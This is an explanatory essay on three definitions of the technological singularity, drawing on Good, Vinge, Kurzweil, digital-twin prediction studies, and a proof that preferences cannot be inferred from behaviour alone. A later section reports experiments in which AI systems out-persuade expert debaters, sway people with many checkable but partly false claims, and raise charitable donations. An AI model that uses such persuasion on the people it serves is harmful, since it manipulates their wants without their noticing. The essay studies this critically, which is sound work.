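# Three definitions of the technological singularity: knowing what people need, knowing everything, and being able to do everything

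## What "singularity" means, and the three readings of it

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history after which technology has changed human affairs so much that earlier experience can't describe them. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version, in which the function is the rate of progress.

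Most people who use the word "singularity" are thinking of artificial intelligence, and most of them describe a process: machines design better machines, change speeds up, or the future stops being predictable. The word can also mean a state that technology has reached. The singularity might be the point at which technology knows what people need, knows everything, or can do everything. These definitions raise the question of whether technology could ever reach such a state, which definitions by process leave open.

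### Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found computer science, died in February 1957. A year later, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) published a memoir, *John von Neumann*, that contains the earliest known use of "singularity" for technology. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which together seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, but later writers often print his sentence as von Neumann's own words. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from a futurist book, introduces it with "Here's what he said". Just before the remark, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that people might stop valuing abstract science,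 because "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The remark therefore concerns human life at large, and it includes no superhuman machine or date.

The mechanism came from the statistician Irving John Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than any human engineer could, those machines would do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Danaylov (2012) points out in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* that Good never used the word "singularity".

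Good also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That comes close to describing an end state in which people no longer need to invent anything. But Good defined the runaway, and derived the claim about the last invention from it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

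The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied von Neumann's word to Good's idea, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then at length ten years later. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four routes to it: computers that wake up, networks that wake up, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would merely get a glut of riches that they never properly absorbed. He also rejected Good's proviso,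 arguing that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

Kurzweil turned the idea into a forecast with dates. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), in the wording that Danaylov reproduces, defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil attributes this change to an exponential trend in technological progress, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He puts the singularity at about 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he has also forecast more than once that AI will match people at everything they can do by 2029 at the latest. Someone who defined the singularity as machines matching human abilities would therefore use Kurzweil's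 own forecast to date it to 2029, about sixteen years before he does.

### Three schools, and what they have in common

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted the meanings that "singularity" had acquired into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger claim.

The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict when new technologies will arrive. Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that the future will differ in kind once something smarter exists. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a superhuman mind would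 do requires being as intelligent as it is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who knew where it would move would have to play chess at its level.

The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, is that intelligence makes technology and technology can now improve intelligence, which creates feedback. The strong claim also requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each leads to an average of *k* others, one initial improvement produces a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … improvements, including the first. With *k* at one half, the total never exceeds 2 and the process dies out. With *k* above 1, it grows without bound until something outside the process, such as a physical limit, stops it. Good's argument shows that a better designer would exist, but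 not that *k* is greater than 1.

Yudkowsky's point in separating the schools was that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends Moore's law, the long-run doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI in order to describe the year 2099 is making exactly the prediction that the Event Horizon forbids. The same forecaster is also assuming a steady pace, which the Intelligence Explosion denies. (Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word, though Vinge's own essay quotes Ulam.)

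The schools all characterise the singularity by how change proceeds or by how little anyone can foresee, and for the three readings this matters more than their differences. Later surveys are similar. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) offers the formula *Singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence* for every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes a process with a conclusion, driven by a loop in which technology and knowledge help to produce each other. Danaylov's list runs from a journalist's worry about mechanical calculators in 1847 to the 2000s, and none of its definitions requires that technology know everything, do everything or know what people need. The closest is Sean Arnott's, which places the singularity at the point where machines understand us better than we understand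 them, but even this definition compares machines with people and does not specify a final state.

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in the foothills of the singularity. On July 22 Elon Musk posted that "We are in the Singularity", and three days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said much the same on a podcast. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, compared these statements and found that the speakers were using the same vocabulary for different positions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that as far as he knew none of the executives had defined the term. He considered several possible meanings separately, including growth beyond human control, the merger of people with machines, the loss of any view into the future, and Good's explosion, and judged that none had come about.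 His verdicts can be disputed, but the only way to answer whether the singularity has arrived is to take each meaning separately.

Marcus also denied the arrival of the age of abundance that Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis expect AI to bring. Writing on the singularity usually describes such end states as later results of it, but the three readings define the singularity as reaching one.

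Even if nobody can predict how events will unfold after the singularity, we may still be able to know something about the state it ends in, and in particular that some end states are impossible. In the chess example, a spectator who cannot guess a single move of a strong program can still be confident that it will beat a beginner. Transpolitica makes the same point with a bomb wired to a radioactive trigger, whose damage everybody can predict without knowing when it will explode.

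### The three readings

Suppose a man is seriously ill and his family asks a machine to cure him. Three different things could enable the machine to do this.

On the needs reading, the singularity is the point at which technology knows what people need. The machine would know whether a sick man needs a cure above all else, needs relief from pain first, or needs to spend the spring at home more than he needs treatment that would keep him in hospital. What he or his family asks for may not settle this. The nearest older idea is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, to the extent that those wishes agree. Vinge similarly imagines a willing servant that "could satisfy your every safe wish", adding in brackets "whatever that means". That servant would have to act on wishes as well as know them, which is more than this reading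 requires.

On the knowledge reading, the singularity is the point at which technology knows everything. It would know every fact relevant to the patient, including the cause of his disease, the state of each organ, and how his body will respond to each possible drug. It would also know a great deal that has no bearing on him. The nearest older idea is Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows all forces and the position and motion of every particle, and calculates the entire past and future from them.

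On the ability reading, the singularity is the point at which technology can do everything. The machine could carry out the cure, whether that meant making a drug, growing an organ or repairing cells one at a time. The nearest older idea is technological maturity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for having nearly all the capabilities that physical law allows. It is more modest than the ability reading because it leaves out whatever physical law forbids.

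The three readings are separate definitions, because a machine could meet some of them without meeting the others. It could know that the man needs a new liver and know every fact about the operation, but have no liver to give him. It could also have the liver and the skill, but operate on a man who did not want the operation.

None of the three readings requires a machine to be conscious. A machine can count as knowing something if it reliably returns the right answer when asked. Transpolitica similarly sets self-awareness aside, because its account of the singularity concerns what machines can do, and they could do it without feeling anything.

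The three readings are a way of sorting definitions. Nobody seems to have published them side by side, and no rival camps hold them. Yudkowsky would say that a definition alone is not yet worth arguing about. His example is an old document by the Extropians, an early futurist group, which defined the singularity as the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what followed from it. This is a fair objection to the three readings too. Each becomes a thesis only when somebody argues that technology can or cannot reach the point it describes.

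### Absolute and relative versions

People seldom mean "everything" literally, so each reading has an absolute version, which does take the word literally, and a relative version, which compares technology with people.

| Reading | Absolute version | Relative version |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Technology knows every need of every person. | Technology knows people's needs better than any person does, or than all people do together, but still misses some. |
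| Knowledge | Technology knows every truth. | Technology knows more than any person, or than all people together, but some truths still escape it. |
| Ability | Technology can carry out every task. | Technology can do more than any person, or than all people together, but some tasks remain beyond it. |

The example of the ill man shows how much the relative and absolute versions differ. A machine that diagnoses him better than any doctor satisfies the relative version in his case. But if his disease has no possible cure, no machine satisfies the absolute version of the ability reading, even if it is far better than his doctors.

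Writers easily slip from the second column to the first. *ASI as the New God* (2024) introduces the term "technological omnipotence" for a device's unlimited power within a fixed set of actions, such as a pocket calculator's power over its few operations. The paper then claims that artificial superintelligence will, by definition, have this omnipotence without any limit on its power or range of actions. In support, it cites Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence would rapidly improve in technological skill, social skill and manipulation until it surpassed earlier levels. But surpassing earlier levels is a relative achievement and does not imply unlimited power. Including unlimited power in the definition also does not show that any machine could have it.

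The absolute version implies the relative one, as long as there is something people cannot do, because technology that can carry out every task can do everything people can and more. The relative version could therefore still be true if the absolute one were proved impossible, but showing that machines have overtaken people is no evidence that they will ever reach the absolute version.

Relative versions look easier to handle, but they still require choices. One is whom to compare the machine with. A machine might beat every individual doctor at diagnosing the ill man and still lose to a panel of specialists who pool what they know, with the man himself in the room. Another is how to combine results across tasks. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the Sydney professors Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who object that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are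 both climbing, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If "better than people" means better at everything people can do, their objection is decisive, because failing at a single childish task is enough to disqualify the machine. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is of this kind. If it means better on some average, the objection does no harm, because the machine can pass with gaps, but the result then depends on who picks the tasks and how they weight them. Bostrom's 1997 definition of superintelligence, which Danaylov reprints, lies between the two, since it requires being much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field".

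A relative version makes sense only if it also specifies in advance which tools people have, for instance by comparing the machine with people who do not have it. Vinge observed in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If "people" includes those who can use the machine, then people can always do at least what the machine can do, and no machine ever gets ahead of them.

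Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, compressed into a short time, would add up to one human insight. A weakly superhuman machine would find only what human doctors could find if they had centuries, but the difference between weak and strong hardly matters to a man with a month to live. On the relative version of the ability reading, the fast machine would count as superior if there were a time limit, but might not otherwise.

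### Thresholds and limits

In all three readings, the singularity is a *point*, and progress can continue forever without there being one. A threshold is a definite level that technology either has or has not crossed. A limit here means a level that technology keeps getting closer to but never reaches.

Suppose the machine fails to cure half of its patients in its first year, and engineers halve the failure rate every year after that. In year *n* the rate is (1/2)ⁿ, which is 12.5% in the third year, 6.25% in the fourth, and about one in a thousand in the tenth. If the best human doctors fail one patient in ten, the machine crosses that threshold in the fourth year, and the relative version comes true. The absolute version requires zero failures. The rate approaches that limit but never reaches it, so the absolute version never comes true, even though progress is steady. The machine may well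 have a year with no failures if it treats only a thousand patients, but that doesn't mean it could not have failed the next one.

Growth without a ceiling does not necessarily help. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the point that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, and that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every year will cross any finite level, however high, and there is no year in which it becomes infinite. Nor does the curve have a special point of its own; whatever makes one moment on it "the" singularity has to come from outside, for example from a comparison with people. And if there are infinitely many truths, as there are in arithmetic alone, a machine that doubles its stock of them each year always has a finite stock and is always missing infinitely many. (Some models do have growth that becomes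 infinite at a finite date, and whether measured growth has that shape is a separate matter.)

Even where a threshold exists, growth alone does not determine when it will be reached. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a weak singularity in relative terms, as the point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. It adds that if the initial gap is wide enough, exponential growth may not close it within any reasonable time. Vinge's essay reports that at a 1992 workshop, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others suspected they were short by a factor of as much as ten billion. The first gap takes about ten doublings to close and the second about thirty-three. With a doubling every two years, hardware alone would match the brain around 2012 by the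 first estimate and around 2058 by the second.

It is also hard to tell whether the singularity has happened. Shivam remarks that one threshold can in principle be checked, because a machine either is or isn't improving its own successor without human direction. Bostrom, according to The Week, is less hopeful about the singularity as a whole. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from beyond which nothing returns, which a person falling in would cross without noticing any change. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* treats the singularity as the point where people can no longer predict or control technology, and people could easily lose that ability without noticing.

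The relative versions of the three readings are easier to test than the absolute ones, because people can run the comparison once someone has specified it. The absolute versions can be refuted but not proved. For example, one patient whom no machine could cure would refute the claim that technology can do everything, but no number of cured patients would prove it.

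## Can a machine know what one person needs? Experiments and a proof

The ill man's family asks for a cure. If the singularity means knowing what people need, the machine has to know whether he needs one. This is easy to confuse with knowing his choices, his wants or his informed wants. His choices include signing the consent form for six weeks of hospital treatment. They may not reveal his wants. Perhaps he signs because his daughter is in the room, but would rather go home. His informed wants are what he would want if he knew the relevant facts, for instance that the treatment helps one patient in ten.

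### What a need is

Philosophers mostly tie need to harm. On David Wiggins's account, a person needs something if he will suffer harm without it, however events might realistically turn out. So a person needs a working liver even if he has never thought about it. Harry Frankfurt distinguished needs that exist only because somebody wants something from other needs. A man who wants to hear an opera needs a ticket, but on Frankfurt's view this need gives others no more reason to provide the ticket than his wish to hear the opera already did.

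Addicts are a harder case, since going without the drug does hurt them. Garrett Thomson handles this by excluding any need that rests on a desire the person would be better off without, according to *The Philosophy of Need*, Metapsychology's review of a book of essays. In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) finds Wiggins's account inadequate and proposes that a person needs something when the quality of his life, or its expected quality, depends on it in a certain way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some philosophers doubt that needs are objective, and some object that distributing goods by need is paternalistic.

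If Colton is right, a claim about need compares a person's life with the thing to the same person's life without it, and nobody lives both. A clinical trial can show that treated patients do better on average, but not how a particular patient would have done without the treatment. Researchers who test whether machines understand individuals therefore measure something easier, either choices or answers to questionnaires. A questionnaire answer is at best evidence of a want. None of the experiments below measures informed wants or needs.

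### Predicting what people say

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that receives detailed information about one real person and answers new questions as that person would. The best-known early attempt is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running American questionnaire on politics, religion, family and institutions) and a personality test, and played economic games for real money. They repeated these tasks two weeks later so that the researchers could measure how consistent each person's responses were.

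The original 2024 version reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the survey, meaning the twins matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Guessing at random gets 35% of the survey answers right, and always picking the most common answer gets 59.3%. A model given only a person's demographics (age, race, politics and so on) does only slightly better, at 60.4%. With the interview and the person's other survey answers, it gets 72.8%. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the interview and surveys close about two thirds of the gap between picking the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

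Some of this is looking up answers, since the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten. For about four in ten, they contain enough to infer it. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. This kind of inference is useful, and good doctors do it too, but it works best on questions close to what the person has already talked about.

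The interviews did not help the model predict how the same people played the games, which included deciding how much money to share with a stranger and whether to trust a partner to return some. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, while people's choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview reveals the values people profess but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake.

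Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, with 164 outcomes in all. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six and scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether the twins put people in the right order, for example whether people who are more worried about privacy have twins whose answers show more worry.

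| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question, with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% was only slightly better than the 73% achieved by a model given no information about the person it was imitating. The 500 answers improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins also varied less than the humans did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 still gave the best overall results, with a correlation of 0.232.

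Two models can be equally accurate even if only one's predictions correlate with people's answers. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, and a twin might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the twin predicts a higher rating for the second person.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Park and colleagues mostly asked about topics people had already discussed, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) fits the same pattern. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey and tested them on 183 questions held back from it, so the test covered familiar topics. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, measured by closeness as in Peng's study, and their best correlation was 0.590,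 roughly three times Peng's figure.

The correlation matters more than the accuracy for the ill man because he is one person, not a population. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain why with a thought experiment in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* If a set of twins gives answers that match the human averages, shuffling those answers at random among the people leaves the averages unchanged but removes any information about anybody in particular. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with twins. The twins could reproduce average effects but provided little information about which individuals departed from them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same for personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to a general expectation of how people score. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception,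 but only for some traits.

### Predicting what people choose

In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict people's choices directly. The work later appeared in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Many of the choices were small gambles, such as repeatedly picking one of two slot machines while learning which pays better. They trained the model on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

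The researchers scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person actually did, so lower scores were better. Centaur scored 0.44, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task scored 0.56. These scores correspond to a typical probability for the actual choice of e^−0.44, or about 64%, for Centaur and about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur predicted choices better in all but one experiment. It also did better than the other models when the researchers changed the cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third slot machine.

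Critics dispute what this success shows. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for the choices it predicts. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the possibility that the model has learned features of its particular dataset. Both objections concern Centaur as a theory of the mind, and they may not matter much to someone who only wants good predictions. But they matter if the singularity means knowing what people need, because a model can predict that a man will pull the left lever without containing anything that corresponds to what he wants.

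Centaur also receives a person's earlier choices in the same experiment before it predicts the next one, so it is partly extrapolating from similar decisions. Information about the person from outside the experiment seems to help less. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which introduces a successor dataset, Psych-201, found that giving models information about the participant did not improve predictions for individuals. It also found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant consistently makes its behaviour less like people's.

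### Why people are a poor standard

All of these scores treat the person's own answer as the correct one, but people contradict themselves in systematic ways.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many students chose the safe bet but then set a higher minimum selling price for the risky one. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

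A machine could predict both responses perfectly and still be unable to tell which bet the student wants more, and the question may have no answer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites two experiments that point the same way. In one, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. In the other, the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

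People also misjudge what will make them happy. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or being denied tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a denial to leave them much unhappier for years. But former assistant professors who had been denied tenure reported being about as happy as those who had won it. The study compared different people, which is weaker evidence than following the same professors through the decision. Still, the forecasters were academics who knew tenure well, so more information about the job would probably not have corrected their mistake about their own feelings.

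This is a problem for using the twin experiments to test whether a machine knows what a person needs. If the ill man is wrong about how he would feel after six weeks in hospital, a faithful twin repeats his error. A machine that understood him better than he understands himself would sometimes have to contradict him, and each contradiction would count as a mistake in the experiments.

A machine can also predict a person's answers more accurately than he repeats them himself. Suppose the man says yes to treatment on four days out of five, at random. Two interviews with him agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A machine that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time, so it beats his own consistency without any deep insight into him. No machine has done this yet on Park's survey. Even an open model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions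 got 75.2%, below the participants' 79.5% agreement with themselves.

### Why perfect prediction would not be enough

Suppose the machine could predict perfectly what the man would do in every possible situation, leaving aside for now whether physics allows that. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it still could not work out from his behaviour alone what he wants.

The proof splits a person into two parts. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. The planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, written p(R), and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the behaviour and has to infer R from it.

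Take the moment when the man leaves hospital and goes home. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Value of home | Value of hospital | How the planner decides | What the man does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Goes home |
| Perfectly bad | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Goes home |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Goes home whatever the values | Goes home |

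In the second row, the man wants to stay in hospital and is perfectly incompetent at getting what he wants. This explanation sounds absurd, but it predicts the same behaviour as the first row in every situation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R does what p does with −(−R), which is R. Watching the man for longer would not help, because the two explanations never make different predictions.

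A machine that settled on the second row would wrongly conclude that the man had been trying and failing to stay in hospital, so it would keep him there. More generally, whatever the machine does, the loss is at least half as large as the worst loss possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two rival explanations, but the paper's main contribution is to show that this fails too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. The indifferent planner is very nearly the simplest explanation possible, because any full account of the man already contains enough information to generate his behaviour, and "he does what he does and wants nothing" adds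 almost nothing to that. A realistic account has to be longer because it must specify each of his biases and its strength, including oddities such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

The claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but don't prove. The rest depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, because any explanation can be the shortest in a sufficiently contrived one. The argument about opposites doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that choosing the simplest explanation can't identify what the man wants.

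### What modest assumptions can do

The obvious reply is that nobody is a perfectly bad planner. People usually try to get what they want and are somewhat good at it. They mostly dislike pain, and when they say they want to go home, they usually mean it. Any one of these assumptions breaks the tie.

A common version assumes that people are noisily rational, choosing each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If home is worth 1 to the man and hospital 0, he goes home with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. If the values are −1 and 0, he goes home about 27% of the time. Given a few dozen similar decisions, the machine can tell which pair of values is his. It can do this because the assumption makes people more likely to choose better options, which excludes the perfectly bad planner from the start.

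Armstrong and Mindermann make this reply themselves. They point out that people judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, which would be impossible unless people shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They think a few such assumptions plus enough data might be sufficient, but the assumptions are hard to choose. Under noisy rationality, mistakes are assumed to be random, so a man who lights a cigarette every day while wishing he could stop would appear to want to smoke. Other researchers have assumed particular biases, such as overvaluing the near future, and inferred the bias and the preference together, which works when the person's bias is one of those they assumed.

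A wrong assumption can also be worse than none, because it leads to a confident wrong answer. People don't entirely agree on which assumptions are right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

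A machine may still be able to learn what a person wants, but the proof shows that some of that knowledge has to come from outside the record of what he does. The proof matters less for some needs than for wants. If the man's liver is failing, a blood test is good evidence that he needs treatment or a transplant, and the machine can ignore his reward function. The proof matters again when the machine has to decide between six more months of life in hospital and three at home. What he needs then depends on what makes his life go well, which a blood test can't measure.

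### When the machine changes the want

So far the man's wants have stood still while the machine studied them. A machine that talks to him may also change them.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how strong this effect can be. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap, but it closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

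The effect extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, raised it by about 7 pence.

Suppose the machine predicts that the ill man will want treatment, then spends fifteen minutes explaining the case for it, and he signs. The prediction was correct, but partly because of the conversation, and an accuracy score can't separate prediction from influence. Hackenburg and colleagues could separate them because they had a control group whose members talked about something else, but there is no control group for one man talking to his own assistant.

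The experiments give reason to doubt that the man's later want is better informed and therefore the one that counts. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false. A man can therefore leave such a conversation feeling that he has learned a great deal, even though his new want isn't an informed one.

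Waiting helps somewhat. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the attitude conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The attitude that survives isn't necessarily the real one, because people also forget good arguments, and returning to an old opinion doesn't prove that it was right for them. These systems were also instructed to persuade, in single conversations with paid strangers. An assistant that only gives advice might push less hard, but it would have far more conversations in which to influence people.

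Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as pushing a person into situations where he acts very badly by the standard of his own reward function. To use this definition, a machine must already know his reward function, which is what it was trying to find out.

### Better than the man himself, and never wrong

Whether a machine meets the relative version depends on whom it is compared with. Given a long interview, it already predicts a person's attitudes better than a guess from demographics does, but not how they play a game for money. It doesn't yet predict a person's answers as well as their own earlier answers do. None of these experiments compared the machine with a husband, a daughter or a longtime doctor, who would be the natural comparison in a patient's care.

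Testing whether a machine knows needs in the strict sense would require a different comparison. Researchers could randomly assign some patients to follow the machine's recommendation and others to follow their own judgment, then compare how their lives went over the next few years. If the first group did better, the machine would know better than the patients what was good for them, at least on average. The tenure study suggests that a machine could do better than the patients, since people forecast their own happiness badly. The relative version is therefore plausible for one person, but evidence that a machine can imitate him supports it only indirectly.

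The absolute version requires the machine to know every one of the man's needs. Contradictory preferences are less of an obstacle than they seem, because if there is no fact about which of two bets a student wants more, a machine that can't name one isn't missing anything. Needs that are real but depend on what makes this man's life good are a greater obstacle. A machine might start with the right assumptions about that and get every answer right, so the proof doesn't refute the absolute version. But nothing the man did could confirm those assumptions. Asking him wouldn't settle it either, because his answer is also behaviour, and years of talking to the machine may have influenced it.

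## Can everyone have what they want? Theorems and surveys on conflicting aspirations

Suppose the ill man and another patient both need a liver, and the surgeons have only one. A machine could know both needs perfectly and still be unable to meet them both. It would satisfy the definition of the singularity as knowing what people need, which doesn't require meeting those needs.

If technology could grow livers, these two patients would no longer be in conflict. Other conflicts are harder to remove. Many people may want something only a few of them can achieve, such as being first or ruling others. People also hold different values, so what one person counts as progress can look like a disaster to another.

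### Room at the top

The British economist Fred Hirsch gave the best-known account of how shared aspirations conflict. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, he argued that no amount of economic growth can satisfy the desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. He called the things people compete for to satisfy these desires positional goods, but never clearly defined the term. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, top jobs, and tourist destinations that other tourists haven't discovered.

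If 1,000 people all want to be in the top tenth by income, 900 of them will fail, because there are only 100 places. If a new technology doubles every income, the same 900 still fail. The economist Robert Frank, whom Tyssedal quotes, observed that the highest places in any ranking are "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". If all 1,000 want to be first, 999 fail. If they all want to rule everyone else, at least 999 fail, because two people can't both have the final say when they disagree.

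The number of failures depends on how many people care about rank. If only 80 of the 1,000 want to be in the top tenth, all 80 could be. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 staff and students at Harvard's school of public health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income and higher rank. Respondents cared least about rank when asked about holidays. The sample was small and unusual, and the question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many people, though not all, want to be ahead.

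Hirsch also thought that the competition wastes effort. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977) illustrates this with a man at a circus who stands on his toes to see better, so everybody behind him has to do the same. Education can work like this. If three good jobs go to the three best-qualified applicants, and every applicant studies for two more years, the same three people get the jobs two years later.

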